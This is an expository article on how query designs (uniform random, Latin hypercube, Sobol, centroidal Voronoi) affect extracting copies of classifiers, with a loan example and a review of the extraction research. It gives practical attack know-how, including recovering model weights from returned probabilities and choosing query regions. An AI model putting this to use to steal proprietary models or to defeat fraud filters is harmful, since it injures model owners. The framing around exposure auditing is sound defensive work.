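# Query sampling for model extraction: uniform random, Latin hypercube, Sobol and centroidal Voronoi designs

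## What it means to copy a classifier through queries

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it inputs, recording its outputs, and training a second model on that record. The models discussed here are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Anyone who can send a classifier inputs of their own choosing can try to copy it without seeing its code or training data. How many inputs they need, and how much that number depends on which inputs they choose, matters to anyone who runs a classifier for others to use.

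A bank might decide on loans with a classifier that uses two features, an applicant's income and savings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every possible applicant is then a point (x₁, x₂) in the unit square. The classifier approves the loan when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1 and refuses it otherwise, so a diagonal line separates the approvals from the refusals. An outsider does not know this rule and can only submit applicants, real or invented, and read the decisions.

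The bank's classifier is the target model, which the outsider queries to build a copy, called the surrogate. A query is one input sent to the target model together with the answer it returns, such as the applicant (0.3, 0.4) and the refusal. The query budget is the largest number of queries that the outsider may send. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this limit to rate limits or cost. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, which for the bank is the diagonal.

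Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and target models agree. Suppose the surrogate approves only when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.1. It disagrees with the bank on a strip just above the diagonal that covers 0.095 of the square, so fidelity is 90.5 per cent for inputs drawn uniformly from the square. For the bank's real applicants, it could be higher or lower, depending on what share fall in the strip.

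Other papers use different terms for these concepts. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers, lists a dozen names for the copy alone, including "knockoff", "student" and "clone". Fidelity is also called "agreement", "similarity" and, confusingly, "extraction accuracy".

### What one answer is worth

Many prediction services return a probability along with the class, which can let an outsider solve for the model's parameters directly. Suppose the bank's classifier is a logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability p of approval. Then log(p/(1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + β, where the two weights and the constant β are unknown. Finding these three unknowns takes three equations, and each query supplies one. If the outsider queries (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6) and gets back probabilities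 of 0.5, 0.731 and 0.731, the left-hand sides are 0, 1 and 1. Solving the equations gives w₁ = 10, w₂ = 10 and β = −10, which specify the whole model, including its decision boundary.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this trick against logistic regressions hosted by Amazon. With d features, d + 1 random inputs are enough to recover the model with high probability. The location of the inputs hardly matters as long as the equations are independent.

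Under label-only access, the target model returns a class without probabilities. From an approval at (0.6, 0.5), the outsider now learns only that this applicant is on the approving side, and a second approval at (0.9, 0.9) adds almost nothing. Inputs near the boundary are the informative ones, but nobody outside the bank knows where the boundary is. Tramèr and colleagues also tried extraction without probabilities. For several kinds of model, their surrogates still matched the targets on more than 99 per cent of the input space, but for some kinds they needed up to 100 times as many queries as equation-solving. The choice of query design, the rule that fixes where queries go, can therefore help most when the target returns only labels.

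### Being right and agreeing with the target

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to judge a copy. Task accuracy measures how well the surrogate's answers match the truth, such as whether an applicant repaid a loan. Fidelity measures how well they match the target model's answers, including its mistakes.

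If the bank's classifier judged 90 of 100 past applicants correctly, a surrogate that repeats all 100 decisions has a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent. Another surrogate corrects all ten of the bank's mistakes but makes five new ones. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, but its fidelity is only 85 per cent because it disagrees with the bank fifteen times. Someone who wants a free loan classifier would choose the second surrogate, but the first is better for predicting what the bank will decide.

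Training a copy on the target model's own training data does not guarantee that the two models will agree. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the adversary had the complete data and the training settings, yet fidelity did not exceed 93.4 per cent.

Jagielski and colleagues call agreement on every input functionally equivalent extraction, and they prove that it is infeasible in the worst case. They construct small neural networks whose output differs from zero only on a tiny fraction of the inputs, so the number of queries needed to find the exception grows exponentially with the width of the network. In the loan example, if the bank records each feature at 256 levels, the square holds 65,536 possible applicants. If the classifier has a single refusal among the approvals, an outsider could have to query nearly every applicant to find it. For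 most purposes, a surrogate that misses that refusal is still an excellent copy, so agreement on a large share of inputs is a more practical goal.

### Who copies classifiers, and why

Tramèr and colleagues name three motives for attackers to copy a classifier: to stop paying for each prediction, to get at private training data through the copy, and to learn enough about a spam or fraud filter to defeat it. Jagielski and colleagues group such motives into theft and reconnaissance. The grouping is useful because the two require different kinds of copy. High task accuracy is enough for theft, but reconnaissance requires fidelity, since an input that fools the surrogate is more likely to fool the target model when the two agree closely.

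Owners can run the same procedure on their own models to find out how exposed they are. Tramèr and colleagues in effect did this when they trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which both host models for customers, then extracted them and told the affected services what they had found. They used 1,150 queries to copy a decision tree trained on the German Credit data set, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Unlike an attacker, an owner can check the surrogate against the original as often as they like, as long as they count those queries separately from the ones an outsider would need to copy the model.

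Some firms copy a model because they have to replace it. In *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers*, Unceta, Nin and Pujol (2019) assume that the model's training data are lost, its internals are unknown and it returns only labels. Training a new model from the original data is then impossible. Even where the data survive, it may be unwelcome, since a new model can behave differently from the one the business relies on. They instead generate artificial inputs, label them with the old model and train the copy on them. *Sampling Unknown Decision Functions to Build Classifier Copies* (2019) uses the same method, and *Towards Global Explanations for Credit Risk Scoring* (2018) applies it to credit models.

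Unceta and colleagues tried copying a classifier using data on 1,328 mortgage applicants in Mexico, with 19 attributes each. A boosted ensemble of decision trees predicted default with an accuracy of 0.79. They copied it into a single decision tree, which a regulator can read, and the copy's accuracy averaged 0.74. A single tree trained directly on the applicant data reached 0.69, so copying the larger model gave better accuracy here. This is one small data set, though, and the result may differ on others.

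These firms don't need to choose their queries carefully. Unceta and colleagues treat the cost of a query as negligible, and in tests on 60 public data sets they drew a million random inputs for each copy. An attacker who pays for each answer can't do that, so an auditor who wants to know what such an attacker could achieve has to count queries as the attacker would.

### Two fields with the same problem

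Work on extraction in computer security goes back to *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), which studied how spammers might probe a filter that answers only "spam" or "not spam". The spammer wants a message that gets through and still sells the product, not a full copy of the filter. For linear classifiers, which like the bank's compare a weighted sum with a threshold, the spammer finds such a message by first estimating the weights. The spammer starts from one message on each side of the boundary, changes one feature at a time until the label flips, and then locates the flip more precisely by repeated halving. Lowd and Meek justified work that appeared to help spammers by arguing that nobody can fix weaknesses they have not found. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues extended extraction to decision trees, neural networks and commercial services, and most of the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues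 survey date from that year or later.

The other field is older and had no adversary. In the 1970s, engineers at Los Alamos simulated a burst in a pipe full of hot, pressurized water as part of research on reactor safety. A complex simulation of this general kind could take hours for a single set of inputs. McKay, Beckman and Conover (2000) compared ways of choosing those inputs in *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables*, first printed in 1979. With 16 runs and four input variables, their new method, Latin hypercube sampling, gave estimates of the average pressure with roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of those from random sampling.

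*Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) described a further aim, which was to use the runs to fit a faster predictor that can stand in for the simulator. Statisticians came to call that predictor a surrogate too. To fit it, they favour space-filling designs, which spread points evenly over a region without using the simulator's outputs. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) reports that these designs are still widely used, and that the points sometimes have to be fixed in advance because all the runs must start together on parallel machines.

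Uniform random queries are the baseline for three space-filling designs. Latin hypercube designs put exactly one point in each equal slice of every feature's range. Sobol designs follow a fixed sequence that keeps the share of points in any box close to the box's share of the volume. Centroidal Voronoi designs place each point at the centroid of the region closer to it than to any other point.

Someone copying a classifier might borrow these designs because both fields deal with a black box that always returns the same output for the same input, and both can run it only a limited number of times. Unceta and colleagues point out that the labels therefore contain no noise, so a flexible enough surrogate can fit every query perfectly, and any remaining error comes from the regions between queries. Leaving fewer large gaps between queries seems likely to reduce that error.

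But the theory behind that remedy assumes a smooth output. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, review the standard result for surrogates that interpolate between runs. Write h for the fill distance, the largest distance from any place in the region to its nearest query. The largest prediction error is then at most

C · h^s · ‖f‖,

where C is a constant, s is larger for smoother surrogates, and ‖f‖ measures how rough the simulated function f is. With s = 2, halving the fill distance cuts the bound to a quarter.

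The assumption may well hold for pressure in a pipe, but it fails for a loan decision, which jumps from refuse to approve at the diagonal. ‖f‖ is not finite for a function with a jump, so the bound gives no guarantee. The largest error is also a poor measure for labels, because unless the surrogate matches the boundary exactly, some applicant right beside it will get the wrong answer, however many queries went into the copy. The area on which the two models disagree can still shrink.

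Some simulations also have outputs that jump from one value to another. In *Adaptive Grid Designs for Classifying Monotonic Binary Deterministic Computer Simulations*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulate an underwater vehicle that either breaks through the ice or fails to. A simplified run takes nearly ten hours on 120 processor cores. They want to find the boundary between success and failure, which is equivalent to a classifier's decision boundary. They reject the usual smooth surrogates because those assume outputs that follow a bell curve, and instead train a support vector classifier, which draws a surface separating the two outcomes.

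They also exploit the fact that thinner ice or a faster vehicle never makes the outcome worse. The bank's rule works in one direction too. If the bank refuses an applicant at (0.4, 0.5), it also refuses everyone with less income and less savings. Many classifiers, such as image classifiers, lack this property, so reductions in the number of queries that depend on it will not carry over to every target.

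No published experiment appears to compare all four designs on model extraction. Direct evidence covers parts of the comparison, and the rest has to come from computer experiments and numerical integration, where the output is usually a number that varies smoothly with the inputs and the goal is often to estimate an average.

### The auditor's steps

An auditor at the bank who wants to know how many queries would copy the loan classifier can proceed as follows.

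1. Choose the region of inputs to query. Here it is the unit square, though with real features somebody has to decide which incomes and savings are plausible.
2. Pick a query design, place a first batch of, say, 100 applicants with it, and record the decisions.
3. Train a surrogate on those 100 queries and nothing else.
4. Measure fidelity on fresh inputs that played no part in the training.
5. Add queries, then retrain and measure again. The new queries can continue the original design, or they can be adaptive queries, whose place depends on earlier answers: after an approval at (0.6, 0.5) and a refusal at (0.4, 0.5), the next one might go between the two.
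6. Stop when fidelity reaches a level fixed beforehand, or when the query budget runs out. If the surrogate reached the level, the running total is the number of queries that a copy of that quality took with that design, and a second run with another design shows how much of it was due to placement.

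## Choosing which region of inputs to query

The auditor first chooses a region to query, and this choice can matter more than the query design. Every design spreads its points over some region, and even spacing is little use if the region is wrong. Suppose a classifier has ten features and the auditor allows each one twice the range it needs. The box of possible inputs then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the necessary volume, so about one of 1,000 evenly spread queries lands in the part that matters, whichever design the auditor uses.

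Unceta and colleagues found a gap of this sort with data on 887,379 loans from the Lending Club website. They used only synthetic inputs to copy a neural network that predicts default from 50 features. The copy agreed with the network on about 96 per cent of the synthetic inputs but on only 55 per cent of the real loans. An outsider who had only the first figure would have overestimated how closely the copy matched the network on real loans.

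### Limits, units and skew

In the loan example both features already run from 0 to 1, but with real incomes the outsider has to choose the limits. If the outsider lets income run up to £10 million and nearly all applicants earn less than £100,000, only 1 per cent of uniform queries will have an income typical of the bank's applicants. If the upper limit is too low, the outsider will miss any rule that applies only to incomes above it.

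Units matter to any design that spreads points by distance. With income in pounds and age in years, a difference of one pound counts as much as a difference of one year, so the design in effect ignores age. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 fixes this. The target model may apply its own scaling, which the outsider doesn't know. In *First to Possess His Statistics*, Tasumi, Iwahana and colleagues (2021) criticize earlier attacks for assuming that the outsider can send values already on the target's scale. Their method sends values in ordinary units, lets the target rescale them, and picks a scaling for the surrogate separately.

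Rescaling does nothing about skew. Most incomes are modest and a few are enormous, so a uniform spread between the lowest and the highest puts most queries among the rich. The usual remedy is to map each coordinate through the feature's quantiles. Write Fⱼ(x) for the share of applicants whose value of feature j is at most x. The design supplies a point (u₁, …, u_d) in the unit cube, and the query sent to the target has the values

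xⱼ = Fⱼ⁻¹(uⱼ).

If a quarter of applicants earn less than £20,000, half less than £30,000 and three quarters less than £45,000, then u = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 map to those three incomes. A quarter of the queries fall between £20,000 and £30,000, as do a quarter of the applicants. But only 1 per cent of the queries cover the best-paid 1 per cent of applicants, so if the bank has a special rule for them, the surrogate will learn it badly.

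A cruder version needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which public statistics often supply. It treats the feature as normally distributed and sets x = μ + σΦ⁻¹(u), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a mean of £35,000 and a standard deviation of £15,000, u = 0.5 becomes £35,000 and u = 0.975 becomes about £64,400. Tasumi and colleagues compared random queries of this kind with uniform random queries between each feature's minimum and maximum. The normally distributed queries gave higher accuracy and fidelity on all four tabular data sets. This is direct evidence that the choice of region affects extraction, although the queries were random rather than space-filling. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly places queries using a grid of quartiles from the attacker's own data.

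*TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) shows that how closely a surrogate matches its target can depend heavily on where the bin boundaries fall. The method cuts each feature into eight bins and generates queries that cover every pair of features' bins evenly. On Adult, a data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the surrogate agreed with a random forest on 84.4 per cent of test records when the bins were fitted to the target's answers, and on 58.9 per cent when they had equal widths. On Mushroom, whose features are categorical, agreement was 91.1 and 91.0 per cent. The Adult gap may overstate the effect of bin placement, because equal-width bins led to agreement of 42 and 33 per cent for two other targets trained on Adult. That is worse than random guessing between two classes, so something besides coverage probably went wrong. Fitting bins to the target also takes queries, and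 a space-filling design by definition can't do it.

### Categories and impossible combinations

The quantile idea also works for categories if each one gets an interval between 0 and 1 as long as its share. If 70 per cent of applicants are employed, 20 per cent self-employed and 10 per cent retired, then u below 0.7 means employed, u from 0.7 to 0.9 means self-employed, and anything higher means retired. Some of the benefit of spacing is lost, since u = 0.1 and u = 0.6 both mean employed. The order of the categories is also arbitrary, so neighbouring categories aren't necessarily similar. A rare category can have an interval longer than its share if it needs to be sampled more often. Tasumi and colleagues instead drew each categorical value at random from existing records.

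Some combinations of input values can't occur. Suppose applicants are 18 to 68 years old and report between 0 and 50 years of employment since turning 18. A 20-year-old can have worked at most 2 years since then, and half of the rectangle formed by these two ranges is impossible. The target model may still return a class for an impossible point, but no applicant could have those values. An outsider who discards such points before sending them saves queries, but the remaining points may no longer be evenly spaced near the edge of the possible region. Alternatively, the outsider can sample age and the share s of adult life spent in work, then compute years of employment as s × (age − 18), so that every point describes a possible applicant.

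### What separate quantiles lose

Mapping each feature through its own quantiles matches each feature's distribution but ignores how the features vary together. Suppose 45 per cent of applicants are above the median in both income and savings, 45 per cent are below it in both, and 10 per cent are above it in one and below it in the other. Mapping the two features separately puts a quarter of the queries in each of the four combinations, so half of the queries go to mixed cases that make up only a tenth of real applicants.

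Querying the mixed cases is useful for the bank's rule. If both medians are 0.5, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 runs only through those cases, so querying them helps locate the decision boundary. These queries are less useful if the boundary lies elsewhere, or if the outsider wants high fidelity on typical applicants and can make only a few queries.

An outsider who knows how the features depend on each other can map them in sequence. They can draw income from its own quantiles, then savings from the quantiles among people with that income: x₂ = F₂⁻¹(u₂ | x₁). This keeps the correlation, but each further feature requires quantiles conditional on all the earlier ones, and public statistics are seldom broken down by more than one or two features.

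The loss is severe for images. Tasumi and colleagues tested their method on the handwritten digits of MNIST by drawing pixel values from summary statistics. The resulting images look nothing like digits, and fidelity was only 36.2 per cent after 37,500 queries. An older attack reached 95.8 per cent with the same number of queries when it started from a few real digits, but only 24.9 per cent without them. Unceta and colleagues also acknowledge that copying image or text classifiers would generally require access to the training data, because realistic inputs occupy a small, curved part of the input space.

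Published statistics can also hurt extraction if they describe the wrong population. For a diabetes classifier, Tasumi and colleagues found published means and variances for five of the eight features, but only for patients who had the disease. They sampled the other three uniformly. Accuracy was 15 points lower and fidelity 30 points lower than when they used statistics from the data set itself.

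The harm from querying a poor region also depends on the surrogate. Unceta and colleagues copied linear classifiers for two data sets with many features, musk-1 and musk-2, using a million uniform queries for each. The original classifiers had accuracies of 0.88 and 0.96. Decision-tree copies reached only 0.54 and 0.50, but logistic regression copies, which are linear like the originals, matched them almost exactly. A linear surrogate can learn the boundary in one place and extend it to the rest of the space, whereas a tree has to learn each part separately, so queries far from the real data help it much less. For high-dimensional data, Unceta and colleagues recommend normally distributed inputs over uniform ones, based on their experience, but they report no comparison.

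### Classes that the queries never find

A surrogate can't learn a class that no query has turned up. Suppose the bank refers some applicants to its fraud team instead of approving or refusing them, and that these applicants fill a region with volume v. A uniform random query misses the region with probability 1 − v, so n independent queries all miss it with probability

(1 − v)ⁿ.

For v = 0.001 and n = 1,000, 37 per cent of audits would end without any sign that the third class exists. Reducing that risk to below 5 per cent takes about 3/v queries, which here is 3,000.

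Evenly spaced queries can remove the risk of missing a region if it is compact and at least as large as the gaps between queries. Every point is within the fill distance h of a query, so any region that contains a ball of radius h must contain a query. For example, 1,024 queries on a 32 × 32 grid in the unit square have rows and columns 0.03125 apart. If the fraud cases fill an upright square with sides of 0.0316 (an area of 0.001), the grid always hits it. The same number of random queries would miss it 36 per cent of the time.

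The shape of the fraud region also matters. If the region is a vertical strip 0.001 wide and as tall as the square, its area is unchanged, but the grid hits it only if the strip covers one of the 32 columns, so the grid misses it about 97 per cent of the time. Random queries still miss it 36 per cent of the time, which makes them a much better choice. If the region is a thousand specks scattered at random, the grid and random queries do equally well.

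With more features, fewer regions are compact enough to be hit reliably. A grid of about 1,000 queries in ten features has only two positions per feature, so a region has to be about half as wide as the box in every feature before the grid is sure to hit it. Many rules depend on only two or three features, so in a ten-feature box they mark out long, thin regions. A design that covers each pair or triple of features well helps to find these regions. Pereira and colleagues chose to cover pairs of bins for this reason.

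In *SODA*, Atrey, Sinha and colleagues (2023) counted how many different classes a model returned for 100 uniform random queries. They used two data sets, both scaled to run from −1 to 1. HAR has 561 smartphone sensor measurements per example and six activity classes, such as walking and sitting. MNIST has 784 pixels per image and ten digit classes.

| Target model | HAR: share of classes found | MNIST: share of classes found |
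|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 66.3% | 29.5% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network | 100% | 90.5% |

All three kinds of model received the same queries from the same box, so the difference comes from how each model divides up the parts of the box that contain no real data. More queries barely helped with the forest. After 5,000 queries on HAR, Atrey and colleagues had still found only about 67 per cent of its classes. Uniform sampling with 5,000 queries would miss a class that filled 0.1 per cent of the box less than 1 per cent of the time, so the missing classes probably each fill less than 0.1 per cent. Atrey and colleagues attributed the forest's resistance to its uneven boundaries. Another possible reason is that hundreds of random measurements average out across the trees, so nearly every random input gets a similar tally of votes. Copying a model also takes more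 than finding its classes, and Atrey and colleagues did not train surrogates.

A class can be common in the data and still fill little of the box. Unceta and colleagues illustrate this with a two-class data set that has equally many records of each class. One class occupied a much smaller region than the other, and both uniform and normal inputs produced only a few points in it. The sampling error in their measure of disagreement is proportional to

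1/√(Np₊) + 1/√(Np₋),

where N is the number of queries and p₊ and p₋ are the shares that land in each class. With 10,000 queries and a class that receives 0.1 per cent of them, the two terms are about 0.01 and 0.32, so nearly all of the error comes from the ten queries in the small class.

They balance the classes by generating more inputs where the scarce class lies until every class has enough. Among their 60 public data sets, three had a class that uniform inputs rarely reached, and they report that balancing largely solved the problem. Balancing suits a firm that can query its own model for free. An attacker who wants 500 examples of a class that fills 0.001 of the input region would need about 500,000 uniform queries. Searching near the examples already found takes fewer queries, but it makes the queries adaptive. Neither approach helps with a class that nobody has found yet.

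### Realistic data and what the target adds

If the region matters this much, an attacker who already has realistic data has solved most of the problem before the first query. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that the most effective extraction attacks rely on inputs from the same distribution as the target's training data. The attacker has therefore already paid for the data, although papers on extraction commonly assume that an attack saves the cost of both collecting and labelling them. The target then supplies mostly labels, much as a hired annotator would, and reveals little more about its decision boundary. In the paper's experiments, access to such data mattered more than the attacker's rule for choosing queries.

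They measured task accuracy rather than fidelity, so an auditor can't use their results to determine how much of the target's decision boundary the attacker has learned.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) did measure fidelity, with label-only access. Their target models sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. They queried each target with images from CIFAR-10 itself, from a similar collection called CINIC-10, and from the image generator Stable Diffusion. For one of the three targets, fidelity on CIFAR-10 test images was as follows:

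| Queries | CIFAR-10 images | CINIC-10 images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.5% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| 5,000 | 88.5% | 82.2% | 69.5% |
| 45,000 | 93.4% | 89.6% | 77.3% |

For all three targets, 1,000 images from the right data set were more useful than 45,000 generated ones. About 5,000 CINIC-10 images were needed to match the first 1,000 from CIFAR-10. Few changes to the query design would probably save queries on that scale.

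The same experiments largely support the claim that the target acts as a labeller. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and the target's own architecture, a surrogate of this target repeated 98.4 per cent of its correct answers but only 21.1 per cent of its mistakes. The surrogate was 96.7 per cent accurate, compared with 93.6 per cent for the target. It had learned to recognize the objects better than it had learned the target's peculiarities. Surrogates of the other two targets repeated 44 and 51 per cent of the mistakes, so the labels can contain more information about a particular model than the first case suggests.

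Researchers disagree about whether attackers can get realistic data. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) treats this as rarely possible and assumes the attacker has none. Oliynyk and colleagues think it highly plausible for image classifiers, because pictures are easy to collect. Both may be right about different targets, since a bank's loan applications are much harder to get than photographs of cats and lorries.

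Attacks without real data usually need millions of queries, or at least 100 for each item in the target's training set, according to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate extraction. Pretrained image generators have cut this number. Oliynyk and colleagues stayed within 45,000 queries, and *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports large reductions in queries on seven data sets with label-only access. In *DiMEx*, Thesia and Suthar (2026) reached 52.1 per cent agreement with 2,000 queries on a data set of house numbers. These results don't really contradict Shafran and colleagues, because the generators were trained on many real pictures, so the attacker still depends on realistic data that somebody else collected.

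Attacks that try to recover a neural network's parameters are a better counterexample. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) assumes that the attacker sees only labels, knows the architecture and can send any input, realistic or not. An attacker who recovers the parameters has learned the model's decision boundary itself, which no hired annotator could supply. Shafran and colleagues leave this line of work out of scope. Its assumptions would not hold for a service that rejects implausible inputs.

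Synthetic queries can work well for tabular models, which are closer to the bank's. Without using any real records, Pereira and colleagues reached 97.0 per cent agreement with a neural network that predicts credit-card default, although the target returned probabilities. The target was also fairly easy to copy, since five rival methods reached 89 to 91 per cent.

An auditor can measure how much realistic data help in extracting a particular model by fixing the design and query budget and varying only what the outsider knows, first plausible input limits, then published statistics, then a handful of real records. An outsider with enough real records can also select queries directly from them. Tasumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of their synthetic queries with real records. Fidelity rose by almost 10 points, to 65 per cent, on a heart-disease data set with 279 features, using 380 queries,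 but by 0.02 points on Adult, which has 14 features, using 500 queries.

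## Generating uniform random, Latin hypercube and Sobol queries

After mapping the chosen region to the unit cube (the unit square in the loan example), the auditor needs a design that places n query points in it. Uniform random, Latin hypercube and Sobol designs all fill the square as n grows, but they differ in how evenly they cover it when n is small and in how easily the auditor can add queries later.

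Most of the theory behind these designs comes from numerical integration, which estimates the average of a function over the cube from its values at n points. For a two-class model, f(x) can be 1 where the model approves and 0 where it refuses, so the average of f is the volume of the approving region, which is one half for the bank. The volume doesn't determine where the decision boundary is, so a design can be excellent for estimating the volume but only a little better than random sampling for finding the boundary.

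### Uniform random queries

A uniform random design draws every coordinate of every query independently between 0 and 1. Five draws in the square might give

(0.12, 0.71), (0.15, 0.66), (0.58, 0.93), (0.61, 0.35), (0.94, 0.88).

The first two applicants are only 0.06 apart and the bank refuses both, so the second refusal adds almost no information. Nobody in the sample has savings below 0.35.

Random points ordinarily form clumps in some parts of the cube and leave voids in others (Owen, 2019, *Monte Carlo Book*). If 100 random queries fall on a region divided into 100 equal cells, about 37 cells stay empty and about 26 receive two or more.

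In return, the auditor gets a guarantee that needs almost no assumptions. If the approving region has volume p, the share of queries that the bank approves is right on average, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and 100 queries, the standard error is 0.05. The formula does not depend on the number of features or the shape of the boundary. The points take almost no compute to generate. The auditor can add queries, stop at any number fixed in advance, or discard some at random, and the resulting set is still a uniform random sample. The auditor can also estimate the error from the answers by replacing p in the formula with the observed share. Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, points out that more even designs can be far more accurate than random sampling, but that their accuracy is harder to measure.

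### Latin hypercube queries

A Latin hypercube design cuts the range of every feature into n equal slices and puts exactly one query in each slice. Write xᵢⱼ for the value of feature j in query i. The design sets

xᵢⱼ = (pⱼ(i) − uᵢⱼ)/n,

where pⱼ is a random ordering of the numbers 1 to n, drawn separately for each feature, and uᵢⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1. The ordering picks the slice and uᵢⱼ picks the place within it.

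For five queries, let the orderings be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for income and 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 for savings, and set every uᵢⱼ to 0.5 so that the points sit in the middle of their slices. The first query has income (1 − 0.5)/5 = 0.1 and savings (3 − 0.5)/5 = 0.5. The full set is

(0.1, 0.5), (0.3, 0.9), (0.5, 0.1), (0.7, 0.7), (0.9, 0.3).

Each fifth of the income range and each fifth of the savings range now holds one applicant. McKay and colleagues saw this as an advantage when only a few inputs matter, because the design covers the full range of every input and no one needs to know in advance which ones matter. If the bank's decision depended on income alone, these five queries would still try five well-spread incomes, while a 2 × 2 grid would try only two incomes, twice each.

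The design does not control how the features combine. If both orderings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the queries are (0.1, 0.1), (0.3, 0.3) and so on up to (0.9, 0.9). Each slice still has one query, but all five queries lie on the diagonal. The bank refuses the first two and approves the other three. Those answers fit the true rule, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, but they fit x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5 equally well. A surrogate that used x₁ ≥ 0.5 would have a fidelity of only 75 per cent on inputs drawn uniformly from the square.

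With five queries, 2 of the 120 possible pairings put all the points on a diagonal. Larger designs almost never do this, but they often have weaker correlations between coordinates. The correlation between two random orderings of n numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten queries. Latin hypercube designs are about as prone to these accidental correlations as uniform random queries.

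Maximin Latin hypercubes reduce it by making the closest pair of points as far apart as possible for a Latin hypercube of the same size. Neighbours in the diagonal design are 0.28 apart. The closest pair in the first design is 0.45 apart, and no other Latin hypercube of five mid-slice points does better. To beat it, applicants in neighbouring income slices would have to be at least three savings slices apart, but the middle savings slice is at most two slices from any other.

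Finding the best arrangement soon becomes hard, since even twenty queries on two features allow 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, pairings. Kamath (2021), in *Intelligent Sampling for Surrogate Modeling, Hyperparameter Optimization, and Data Analysis*, warns that finding an optimal design can take a prohibitive amount of computation as the numbers of queries and features grow. A faster method draws a few hundred ordinary Latin hypercubes and keeps the one with the largest minimum distance. Another swaps two applicants' savings whenever that moves the closest pair farther apart, which still leaves one query in each slice. Both take computing time but no queries, so they suit an auditor who can get only a limited number of answers. McKay and colleagues proved that estimates from a Latin hypercube are right on average, but their proof requires orderings drawn at random. A search favours some orderings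 over others, so the proof no longer applies.

A Latin hypercube is hard to extend by just a few queries. A sixth query can't join the five above, because six queries need slices one sixth wide and the old points don't fit them. The auditor can, however, double the design by cutting each of the five slices in half. Every feature then has ten slices, five with an old query and five empty, and five new queries can fill the empty ones. Similarly, an auditor who has sent 100 queries can add another 100 but usually not another 50. The new points may land close to old ones, so a maximin design generally stops being maximin after doubling. Kamath turned to other methods largely because Latin hypercubes could not be extended in small steps.

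### What slicing gains on three boundaries

McKay and colleagues also proved that Latin hypercube estimates have a variance no larger than random ones if the output is monotonic in every input, meaning that it always rises or always falls as that input increases. The bank's rule meets this condition. Drew and Homem-de-Mello cite a later extension in which the output need not be monotonic in one of the inputs.

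That theorem doesn't say how large the gain is. Stein (1987), in *Large Sample Properties of Simulations Using Latin Hypercube Sampling*, answered this for large n by splitting the function into parts:

f(x) = μ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d) + r(x).

Here μ is the overall average of f, and gⱼ(xⱼ) is the average of f over all inputs with that value of feature j, minus μ. The remainder r is the part of f that comes only from combinations of features. The estimated average of f has variance Var(f)/n under random sampling but close to Var(r)/n under Latin hypercube sampling, because covering each feature evenly makes the estimated average of every gⱼ almost exact.

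Three boundaries in the square show how much this can vary.

**A boundary parallel to an axis.** Suppose the bank approves anyone with income of at least 0.305 and ignores savings. Then f depends on x₁ alone, so r is zero and the leading term of the variance disappears. With 100 Latin hypercube queries, 69 income slices lie wholly above the threshold and one straddles it, so the bank approves either 69 or 70 applicants. The true share is 69.5 per cent, so the estimate is always off by 0.005. With 100 uniform random queries, the standard error is 0.046.

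When the approval boundary is **the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 1**, an applicant with income x₁ is approved at a share x₁ of all possible savings levels. So g₁(x₁) = x₁ − 1/2, which has variance 1/12, and g₂ has the same variance. The variance of f is 1/4, which leaves 1/4 − 1/12 − 1/12 = 1/12 for r. The variance per query therefore falls from 1/4 to 1/12, and 100 Latin hypercube queries estimate the approved share about as well as 300 random ones. If the bank added up many equally weighted features and put its threshold in the middle, slicing would still remove about 64 per cent of the variance, compared with 67 per cent here.

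Suppose a fraud check passes applicants whose income and savings are both in the upper half or both in the lower half, and flags everyone else, so the outcomes form a two-by-two chessboard. At any income, half of all possible savings pass, and vice versa, so g₁ and g₂ are both zero. All of the variance is in r, and slicing does not reduce it. For an even number of queries, the exact variance is 1/(4(n − 1)), slightly higher than the 1/(4n) of random sampling. With two queries, it is twice that of random sampling, because the two applicants are in opposite halves on both features and so always get the same answer.

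Slicing is unlikely to help much in general, partly because some rules depend on combinations of features. Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli (2011), in *Comparison of Latin Hypercube and Quasi Monte Carlo Sampling Techniques*, observe that Latin hypercubes can be no better than random numbers for high-dimensional integration.

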